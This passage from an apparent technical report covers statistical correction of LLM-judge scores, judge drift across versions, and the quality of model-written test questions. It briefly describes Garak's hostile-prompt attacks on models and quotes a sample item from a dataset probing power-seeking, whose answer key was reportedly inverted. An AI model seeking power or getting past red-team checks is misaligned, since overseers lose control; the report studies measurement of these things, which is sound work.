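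*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, corrects the score without estimating *p* and *q*. People label a random sample of the target's answers, and the judge scores both the sample and a much larger set. The evaluator then subtracts the judge's average on the sample from the human average and adds the difference to the judge's average on the larger set. Suppose people pass 88 of 100 sampled answers, and the judge passes 84 of the same 100 and 87.8% of the larger set. The estimate is 87.8 + (88 − 84) = 91.8%.

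This estimate is unbiased but can be noisy. In the example, its standard error is 3.5 points, still worse than the 3.0 points from human labels alone. A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the larger set − judge's average on the sample)

The judge passed 84% of the sample but 87.8% of the larger set, which suggests that the sample had a higher share of wrong answers and that the human average of 88% is probably a little low. The weight λ determines how much of the 3.8-point difference to add to the human average. Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge out, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI estimate. In the example, the best value is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 88 + 0.35 × 3.8 ≈ 89.3%.

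The value of the judge follows from the variance of this estimate. With unlimited judge scores, the judge's average on the larger set has no random error, so all the noise comes from the *n* labelled answers. If *h* is the human label and *g* is the judge's verdict, each 1 or 0, the variance is:

Var(h − λg) / n = [Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, g) + λ² Var(g)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(h, g) / Var(g). Substituting that value, and writing ρ for the correlation between *h* and *g*, gives:

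Var(h) × (1 − ρ²) / n

Human labels alone have a variance of Var(h) / n. Each label therefore does the work of 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels when the evaluator also has unlimited judge scores. In the example:

- Var(h) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Var(g) = 0.878 × 0.122 ≈ 0.107
- Cov(h, g) = 0.828 − 0.9 × 0.878 ≈ 0.038
- ρ² ≈ 0.148, so 1 / (1 − ρ²) ≈ 1.17

Although the judge agrees with people 88% of the time, combining 100 human labels with any number of its scores gives an estimate only as precise as 117 human labels would give alone. A judge that passed everything would agree with people 90% of the time but wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

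Cohen's kappa is a better guide than raw agreement because it is close to ρ when the judge and people pass similar shares of the answers. Here kappa is 0.38 and ρ is 0.385. The kappa of 0.60 for pass-or-fail verdicts on German law exams would give a saving factor of about 1.6.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same reasoning to plan how many human reviews to collect. If a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge, it will still need at least 200 × (1 − ρ²) with one. If ρ² is 0.7, this minimum is 60, and a study with 2,000 judge scores would need 65. For the judge in the example, the minimum is 170.

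Kim also recommends collecting more human reviews where the judge is weak. Suppose ρ² is 0.8 for one half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The cheapest plan then has 33 human reviews in the first half and 61 in the second. The gain over spreading reviews evenly is modest, at most about 13% in Kim's examples.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than tuned PPI if it relies only on pass-or-fail verdicts for a random sample of the target's answers. They also prove that the saving factor is at most two when the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% and no higher than the target's true score. With such a judge, which is no more accurate than the target, the evaluator still needs at least half of the human labels, however many answers the judge grades.

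Their proof works through the possible error rates case by case, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Someone who bets that every answer is right loses a share 1 − *b* of the bets. Following the judge loses at least as many, because its agreement is no higher than *b*, and betting against the judge is no better. The judge's verdicts therefore can't improve on betting that every answer is right.

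If a share *r* of the answers with the same verdict are right, the variance within that group is *r*(1 − *r*). The larger of *r* and 1 − *r* is at least one half, so the variance is at least half of the smaller one. The smaller one is also the share of bets lost in that group by betting on the likelier outcome. Across both verdicts, this loss averages 1 − *b*, so the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is at least (1 − *b*)/2. The total variance is *b*(1 − *b*), so the unexplained share is at least 1/(2*b*), which is at least one half. The explained share, ρ², is therefore at most one half, and 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most two.

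For a target that is right 90% of the time, the limit is slightly lower, at 1.8. To reach it, a judge would have to fail all 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 and only 100 of the 900 right ones. The judge in the example is far from this. Of the answers it fails, 59% are right.

Dorner and colleagues also show that ρ² can't exceed the lower of *p* and *q* for any judge that does better than chance. The lenient judges that caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback on Python programs could therefore have a saving factor of at most 1.33, whatever the target's true score.

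### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving factor for real judges and targets. On MMLU, the factor was below two for nearly every combination, and often far below. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a weak model, when the leading models of 2024 judged it. Even GPT-4 had a factor below two when it judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. They also calculated the factor for each of the 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, the factor was higher in most subjects than on the whole test, but it stayed below two in every subject. The factor exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4.

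On MT-bench, the researchers compared GPT-4's preferences with the majority votes of experts for six models, leaving out ties. The factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If a model wins half of its comparisons and GPT-4 agrees with people 85% of the time whichever answer they prefer, ρ is 0.70 and the factor is 1.96. The theorem doesn't apply here, because GPT-4's agreement is well above the model's 50% win rate. The factor stays below two because GPT-4 doesn't predict people's preferences well enough.

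Newer judges have not necessarily done better. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge Claude Opus 4 against three rival models, using votes from Chatbot Arena. The error rates they report imply saving factors of only about 1.02 to 1.28.

### When a judge can save more

A judge that gives a probability provides more information than one that only passes or fails an answer. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B this way on MMLU, the label savings rose for every model they evaluated. The savings factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. They prove a version of the limit for such scores, but only for tuned PPI, so other methods may do better. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a method that could fit a curved relationship between judge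 ratings and true quality gave narrower confidence intervals than tuned PPI.

The theorem also covers only unbiased estimates, and a biased estimate can be closer to the truth. In the example, the judge's raw score is 2.2 points too low, but with unlimited answers it has no random error. An evaluator would need 186 human labels to reduce the standard error of the human average to 2.2 points. But without human labels, nobody would know that the bias was so small. The same judge's score would be off by 21 points for a target that was right half the time.

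Another way to use fewer labels is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for other targets. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes fresh labels for each target. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the resulting estimates can be badly wrong when the error rates differ between targets. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points.

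| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw error much worse and still gave a confident interval in favor of the wrong model. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only tuned PPI favored the right model, but its interval missed the true difference. Fiedler concludes that evaluators should distrust every estimate when J is this low, which seems right.

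A judge can most reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the target, Dorner and colleagues' limit on this reduction rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε. A judge with a fifth as many errors could therefore reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of ten. In their MMLU experiments, the judge had to answer the same questions as the target, so judging was as hard as the task. A reference answer or a tool that runs the target's code can make judging easier.

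Suppose a reference answer lets the judge in the example pass 98% of the right answers and fail 95% of the wrong ones. Its agreement rises from 87.8% to 97.7%, and its saving factor from 1.17 to about 4.5. An expert must write a reference for each question but can reuse it for every later target, whereas the labels for PPI apply only to the target whose answers people labelled.

Better instructions are not always enough to make a judge accurate. With a detailed rubric, the judge in FrontierFinance had a correlation of 0.627 with the lead expert, which gives a saving factor of about 1.6. A rubric lists what to look for, but the judge still has to work out whether a financial model is sound.

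### Separating the grader from the target

PPI can correct a score without showing where the judge goes wrong. For that, UK AISI has developed a regression framework, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe. It estimates the quality of the targets and the habits of the graders together. For grades from 1 to 10, the framework gives each answer a position φ on a continuous hidden scale, with cut-off points between one grade and the next. The simplest version with two targets is:

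φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × target

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, and the target variable is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. A negative grader coefficient, β₁, means the judge is stricter than the person by 2|β₁| on the hidden scale. Model A's lead over model B is 2β₂, where β₂ is the target coefficient. The framework is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. The hidden scale has no natural units, so an evaluator has to simulate grades from the fitted model to convert a difference into points.

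A judge that is equally strict with every target doesn't change how the targets rank. To find errors that do change the ranking, the evaluator adds a term for each combination of grader and target. If company A's judge rates company A's model higher, relative to the other targets, than other graders do, the term for that pair will be positive, which is a sign of self-preference. Other terms can measure whether graders disagree on some questions or whether a judge prefers longer answers.

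The framework can also explain low agreement. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between people and judges was worse than chance, but it rose substantially after the researchers adjusted for each grader's average strictness. The graders had disagreed mostly about how high the grades should be, and much less about which answers were better.

All the examples use simulated data, so they don't show how biased real judges are. The framework also needs human grades for each target, because without them it can't distinguish a judge's favouritism from real quality. When there are many graders, a hierarchical version pulls each grader's estimate towards the average for its type, human or model. This reduces noise but adds a little bias, and the factor-of-two theorem doesn't cover that trade-off.

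### Confidence intervals for judged scores

A confidence interval around a raw judge score can be narrow and still miss the true score. If the judge in the example graded 10,000 answers, the usual 95% interval would run from 87.2% to 88.4%, excluding the true score of 90%. Grading more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A valid interval must also account for uncertainty about the judge's errors, which depends on the number of human labels.

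Lee and colleagues derived such an interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction and tested it in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. The interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, as intended. The raw interval almost never did, except at the few true scores where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

Valid intervals can still be too wide to use. Chen and colleagues labelled a random tenth of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, or 41 to 49 per pair of models, and calculated 90% intervals for Claude Opus 4's win rate. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which rules out almost nothing. The tuned PPI intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. But a standard formula gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide from the human votes alone, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

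Judge bias also affects tests of whether one system is better than another. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw judge scores too often find differences that don't exist. For many agreement measures used with numerical scores, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a closely matching judge adds little noise, so even a small bias can look significant. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant result that was entirely false.

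Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common significance tests and requires at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The judge in the example, with 88% agreement and a ρ² of 0.148, would be too poor to use by this rule.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the judge's true positive and true negative rates for each target, with confidence intervals, and state whether and how they corrected the scores. When the error rates clearly differ between two targets, evaluators shouldn't use one set of labels to correct both. A shared correction can also mislead when the measured error rates are similar. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the two models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared Rogan–Gladen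 correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

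## What happens when the tested models or the judge are replaced

Human labels show how accurate one judge is on answers from particular models, but both the judge and the models soon change. A newly tested model may make different mistakes from the models whose answers people labelled, so the judge's error rates can change even if the judge doesn't. A new judge may give the same answer a different score than the old judge did, so evaluators can no longer compare scores from before and after the switch.

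### Answers from newer models

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges trained on older models' answers can assess those of newer models. The judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, all small models with extra training in judging.

The main test used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers divided the models that answered them into a weak group and a strong group. The weak group, which included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The strong group, which included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%. Most of the strong models were also newer. The judge compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so it couldn't rely on differences in style between models. It scored a point only if it chose the right answer in both orders in which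 the pair was shown.

For training, GPT-4o wrote sample judgements, some correct and some incorrect. The researchers used them in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to imitate the correct judgements.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to make correct judgements more likely relative to incorrect ones.
- The combined method does both at once.

The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first column of figures shows the change when a judge trained on weak models' answers was used to judge strong models' answers. The other two columns compare that judge with one trained on strong models' answers.

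| Judge and training | Moving to newer answers | Retraining: effect on newer answers | Retraining: effect on older answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral 8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
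| Mistral 24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

All nine judges did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and retraining helped every one. The drop probably came from the mismatch between the answers a judge was trained on and those it had to assess. Eight of the nine retrained judges did better on the newer answers than on the older ones, so the newer answers weren't simply harder to judge.

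The paper's conclusion that larger judges benefit more from new data doesn't hold. Its text attributes the 7.6-point gain to the 24B judge with DPO, but its charts show that gain for Ministral 8B with both methods. With DPO alone, Llama 8B gained the most.

Evaluators may not need to retrain judges from scratch. When Singh and colleagues trained the old DPO judges for about 1,000 more steps on newer answers, the Ministral and Mistral judges came within 0.7 points of fully retrained ones, while the Llama judge remained 3.3 points behind.

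New questions reduced the judges' accuracy even more than new models did. In 17 of 18 cases, judges were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on fresh answers to the training questions. The average loss was 4.9 points and the largest was 10.2. The move to answers from newer models had caused an average loss of 3.6 points. The judges had probably learned something about the solutions to the training questions. This is a problem for evaluators who write new questions once models can solve the old ones.

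These results cover small judges and questions with checkable answers. The losses were also smaller on MMLU-Pro, at 0.1 to 1.8 points. A general model that follows a grading prompt has not been trained to grade on a set of older answers, so its performance may drop less on newer ones. But its performance can still vary with the model being graded, as it did for GDPval's GPT-5 grader and for Mistral Large on biology questions. A judge that did well on older models therefore needs to be checked again on newer ones.

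### A new judge on the same answers

A newer judge is not always more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive MiniMax releases on three sets of answer pairs. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a clear improvement, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. No MiniMax update changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, although the tests could have missed small gains. The most accurate judge also varied between sets. GLM-5.1 came first on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena votes.

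Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how a new judge version changes the results themselves. They had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals, taken from submissions to machine-learning conferences, and measured how much of the top 30% changed. Part of this turnover was noise, since scores also vary when the same judge runs twice. The last column gives the turnover beyond that noise.

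| Change of judge | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond noise |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral was therefore noise. Gemma had the smallest change in average score, which could have been due to chance, but by far the largest real change in which proposals ranked highest.

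The new version of Gemma was stricter than the old one with the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient with those they had rated highest, so the averages don't show how much it changed. The change was probably an improvement. On a small set of test cases, the gap between its average scores for sound and flawed proposals was almost four times as large as the old version's.

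Mistral Small 3.2 failed in a different way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score, so which proposals made the top 30% depended mostly on how the software broke ties. Its explanations were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores, so a prompt that works with one version of a judge can evidently fail with the next. The same model had no such problem when it judged code reviews.

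Commercial judges also change between versions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off.

Replacing a rule-based grader with a language model can change many of the verdicts. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a program that attacks a model with hostile prompts and reports how often the attacks succeed. Most of its built-in graders follow fixed rules, such as searching for keywords. The researchers had Grok-4.1 judge about 23,000 answers that Garak had also graded. Its verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

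The evidence is mostly against keyword rules. On the 22 categories, GPT-5.2 agreed with Grok 89% of the time and with Garak's own graders 72% of the time. GPT-5.2 had agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 answers. But the choice of judge model also matters. In attacks that test whether a model repeats its training data, GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's rules on 88% of answers, with Grok on 79% and with GPT-4o on only 61%.

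Erez and colleagues' main finding is that the reported success rate can vary by up to ±33% depending on the grader. This range comes from how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. It is a worst case, because the success rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went in the same direction.

### Keeping the old judge or upgrading

An evaluator who keeps the same judge can compare this year's scores with last year's, but the judge may become less accurate as the models it tests improve. Upgrading may provide a better judge, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Keeping the same judge makes sense for a short series of tests, or when a consistent trend matters more than a small error. It makes less sense when the result decides whether a new model is safe to release, because the judge's accuracy on that model then matters more than comparability.

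Evaluators may not be able to keep a commercial judge fixed, because the provider can retire the model or change its behavior without telling users. A drop in scores could then mean that the tested model got worse or that the judge got stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the tested models. The evaluator keeps a set of human-labelled answers, called *anchors*, and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

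Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through simulated streams of 1,200 answers. The new judge's average scores were at most 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescoring one of 200 anchors after every fifth answer detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Rescoring one of 50 anchors after every twentieth answer detected it in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Even the better setup typically needed about 500 answers to detect the change.

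The statistical test also has to allow for repeated checking. When Li applied an ordinary significance test after every rescored anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing had changed.

### Bridging from one judge to the next

An evaluator who upgrades can keep the results comparable by running both judges on the same answers:

1. Save the targets' answers as well as their scores, along with the judge's prompt and settings.
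2. While the old judge is still available, have both judges score the same answers, including some from the newest targets. Run the old judge twice to measure its noise.
3. Have people label a fresh random sample of these answers without seeing either judge's verdicts. Calculate each judge's true positive and true negative rates for each target.
4. If the new judge is accurate enough, rescore all the saved answers with it and publish the results as a new series.

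Suppose the old judge passed 70% of model A's answers last year, and the new judge passes 78% of model B's this year. When the new judge rescores model A's saved answers, it passes 75% of them. The change of judge therefore accounts for 5 points of the 8-point difference, and model B is only 3 points better.

The human labels show whether the 3-point difference between the two models is real or comes from the new judge treating them differently. The labels have to be new, because the old ones don't cover model B's answers.

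Singh and colleagues' results suggest that rescoring old answers is usually safe. On older answers, the retrained judges ranged from 3.3 points less accurate to 2.1 points more accurate than the judges they replaced.

Converting the old scores with a formula is cheaper, but it works only if the new judge is stricter or more lenient in a consistent way. If two answers both scored 3 with the old judge and now score 2 and 4, no formula based on the old score can recover the difference. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls, on items of known quality, to find out what an evaluator needs to do:

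- If more than half of the new scores are identical, or the judge barely distinguishes good items from bad ones, don't use it.
- If the order of the items changes more than it does between two runs of the same judge, rescore the old answers or keep the old judge.
- If only the general level has moved, and more than 10% of the items cross the cut-off, convert the old scores.

Zhang and Yang settled on these thresholds after seeing some of their results, so the test needs more trials on other judges. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 met the test for conversion. Before conversion, 33% of proposals fell on opposite sides of the cut-off under the two judges, and after it 19% still did.

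### A public benchmark that changed its judge

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 100 research tasks that each call for a long report. Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged the reports since July 2025, but Google planned to retire that model on 17 June 2026. The benchmark's developers announced on 24 April that they would need a new judge.

By 11 May the developers had tried three candidate judges on 200 reports that people had already rated. On an average of four measures of agreement with people, GPT-5.5 scored 71.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 70.1. The developers chose GPT-5.5, although differences this small could easily be due to chance. The 200 reports came from only four agents, so the test shows little about how well GPT-5.5 judges other agents' reports.

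After the judge changed, the developers accepted results from either judge until the end of May and listed them on separate leaderboards. From June they planned to maintain only the GPT-5.5 leaderboard. They would rescore the agents from their original paper, but anyone else had to resubmit their results to stay in the ranking.

The developers announced this before the new leaderboard was ready, so the announcement doesn't show how many places each agent moved. The cause of any movement would also be uncertain, because the developers simultaneously changed how their software prepares long reports for grading.

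Separate leaderboards for each judge are still better than one that mixes judges. Steel publishes a single table for DRACO, another test of research agents, where three judges graded different rows. Steel warns that the choice of judge shifts scores by 10 to 25 points. The top rows are Anthropic models, and an Anthropic judge graded them, so their lead could partly reflect self-preference.

A measure can also need replacing because the tested models have improved. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, describes a score based on how often users have to correct a model. The newest models need fewer corrections, but the old method didn't capture this advantage. Arena changed the method and promised to publish recalculated versions of earlier scores.

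### Labelling time and the pace of releases

Collecting new human labels is the slowest part of checking a judge, and new models can arrive within days of each other. Uzwyshyn's *Benchmarking Agentic AI Synthesis* lists four major releases in April 2026: Claude Opus 4.7 on the 16th, Kimi K2.6 on the 20th, GPT-5.5 on the 23rd and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the 24th. Google's Android Bench added eight models and archived six on 8 July, according to Android Developers' *Changelog*. The archived models included Claude Opus 4.6, which had been among the best judges in Norman and colleagues' tests that spring.

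The nine days from 16 to 24 April contained seven working days, or 56 hours of work per person. The table shows how long people would need to label answers from all four models once, estimated from the labelling times that Dev, Jain, Patwardhan and their colleagues reported.

| Answers to label | Hours per model | Hours for four models | People needed to finish in seven working days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
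| 100 school essays | 11 | 43 | 1 |
| Feedback on 366 Python programs | 40 | 160 | 3 |
| 220 professional tasks from GDPval | over 220 | over 880 | at least 16 |

People can grade short answers fast enough to keep up even with a burst of releases like this one. Grading professional work would take at least 16 full-time experts, and more to cover all 44 occupations. These figures leave out recruitment and training, and allow only one label per answer, while testing whether a judge can replace a person takes at least three.

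Combining the labels with judge scores reduces the amount of labelling needed, but by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model being tested. Evaluators can reduce it further by labelling a small sample for each new model and collecting a full set only when something has clearly changed. If a judge used to mark 8% of right answers as wrong, a sample of 50 right answers would normally reveal a rise to 24%, which is 12 errors instead of 4. It wouldn't reveal a rise to 12%, which is only 6 errors.

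DeepResearch Bench chose its new judge 17 days after announcing the change and 18 days after GPT-5.5 came out. It could move that quickly because it reused old human ratings. Evaluators under similar pressure will often do the same, and will then know least about the judge's accuracy on the newest models. Writing test questions faster won't help, because people still have to label the answers.

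## Language models as writers of test questions and scenarios

Language models wrote about two-thirds of the questions in the Advanced AI Risk dataset, an early set of tests for dangerous tendencies, and people wrote the rest. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published it in 2022 as part of *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Its roughly 24,500 multiple-choice questions cover 16 categories, including the desire for power and the willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. One question asks whether the tested model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help, and the answer "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as power-seeking.

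A pre-release version of Claude wrote each question from a description of the behaviour and a few examples. A separate request to a model determined which answer displayed the behaviour, and crowdworkers checked some of the results. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 analysis, found many faults that remained after these checks. Some entries had answer choices but no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. A few answer choices contained hints, such as "(PICK THIS)".

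The human-written and model-written questions also gave different results, although they were supposed to test for the same tendencies. On average, the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the answer displaying the behaviour differed by 23 percentage points between the two sets. For power-seeking, it chose that answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. But the answer key for power-seeking was inverted, according to the analysis. If that error affected only one of the two figures, correcting it would shrink the gap from 63 points to 13.

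The human-written questions weren't a reliable standard either. GPT-4o-mini rated their quality at 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. When the researchers had a 2024 model write new questions, the average gap in results fell to 2 or 3 points, but only after they steered it towards the topics that people had written about. The original gap therefore probably came partly from a weak question-writing model and partly from a different choice of topics.

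### From description to finished test

Most current methods for producing a model-written test have some version of these steps:

1. Source: a person supplies a description of the skill or behaviour, or documents to base the questions on.
2. Draft: a model writes questions with answers or grading criteria, often with quotas for topic, format and difficulty.
3. Automatic filter: software removes duplicates and malformed entries, and a judge model looks for ambiguous questions and wrong answers.
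4. Human check: people read all the questions or a sample.
5. Trial: several models take the test, and the evaluator looks for questions that don't help to tell them apart.

The trial usually measures each question's *discrimination*, which is the correlation between answering that question correctly and doing well on the rest of the test. A question that every model gets right has no discrimination. If weaker models get a question right more often than stronger ones, its discrimination is negative, which often means the answer key is wrong.

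Behavioural questions have no correct answer, so they need a different test. The 2024 analysis asked a model to give the most power-seeking answer it could, then the least. When the model gave the same answer both times, the question was often confusing or mislabelled, or its subject made the model refuse.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these steps to 16,669 questions about computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's beliefs. Six models wrote nearly all of the questions from summaries of the topics in existing tests. The filters removed 11%, and at least ten models answered the rest.

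| Writer | Questions removed | Average discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Zheng, Luo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.62 between the two columns and conclude that writers that produce more faulty questions also produce less informative ones. This result depends almost entirely on GPT-5-mini. Among the other five writers, the correlation is about −0.15.

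The study also found only a moderate correlation, 0.37, between how well a model answers questions and how well it writes them. Few models were tested in both roles, so this could easily be chance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) argues instead that more capable models tend to write better tests, but its human check was one person rating 50 tasks. An evaluator can't safely choose a model to write tests by its own test scores alone.

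Human checks can also be uninformative. Two people examined 150 of the *BenchBench* questions, and both completed their ratings for 146. Between them, they flagged five questions as fatally flawed, but their 97.3% agreement rate implies that they agreed on only one of the five. Their ratings of whether the answer key was correct agreed no better than chance, partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale.

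### Comparisons with human-written tests

The cleanest way to compare models with people as question writers is to give a model a job that people have already done. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. DROP questions are about quantities in a Wikipedia passage and may require adding or comparing numbers. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what follows from a negative statement, and whether it notices when the passage is changed slightly.

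When given to a model, the instructions written for human crowdworkers produced mostly invalid questions. After several rounds of new prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write eight candidates per passage and filtered them with further model calls. In the final samples, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions followed the guidelines. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared the human and model versions side by side. They preferred the model's version slightly more often for every type of question and edit except one.

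For the trial, Gill and colleagues used only valid questions for which at least two of three people agreed on the answer. The table gives the average scores of five models, in per cent.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
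| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The model-written questions were easier for every model. On DROP, the five models kept the same order, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last to first. A stricter CondaQA score requires a model to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. By that score, Llama went from first to last, falling from 51.2% to 36.4%. Judging from the percentages, each test probably had fewer than 50 groups of four versions, so some of the reordering could be chance. The increase in DROP scores, 17 to 24 points for every model, is much harder to attribute to chance.

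Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo also write easy questions. On the English computer-science test in *BenchBench*, the answering models got 85% to 91% of each writer model's questions right, even though the writers had quotas for hard ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) compared questions by GPT-4o mini with three human-written benchmarks. The model's questions covered a wider range of knowledge but had less varied wording, and its hardest questions were easier than the hardest human-written ones.

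Variety can also conflict with correctness. In *YourBench* (2025), people checked about 2,000 questions written by different models. o3-mini's questions were among the most reliably clear and answerable, but many were routine. Qwen2.5 32B wrote more varied questions, but slightly fewer of them were valid. An evaluator who chooses a model only for its low error rate may therefore get a repetitive test.

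Exams for medical students can be used to compare AI-written and human-written questions without relying on models to answer them. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 students took an exam with both kinds of question. Average discrimination was 0.19 for the AI-written questions and 0.29 for the human-written ones. Most of the difference was among the weakest questions. The five best AI-written questions averaged 0.44, close to the 0.49 for the five best human-written ones, but the five worst averaged −0.07, compared with 0.11. Trying out the questions beforehand and removing the worst would therefore have closed much of the gap.

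Other exams show smaller differences. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that AI-written questions were easier than human-written ones but discriminated about as well. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, 15 model-written questions based partly on lecture slides and past exams were similar in difficulty and discrimination to 14 written by teaching staff. However, both sets discriminated poorly, with averages of only 0.08 and 0.09.

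### Building a cheaper substitute

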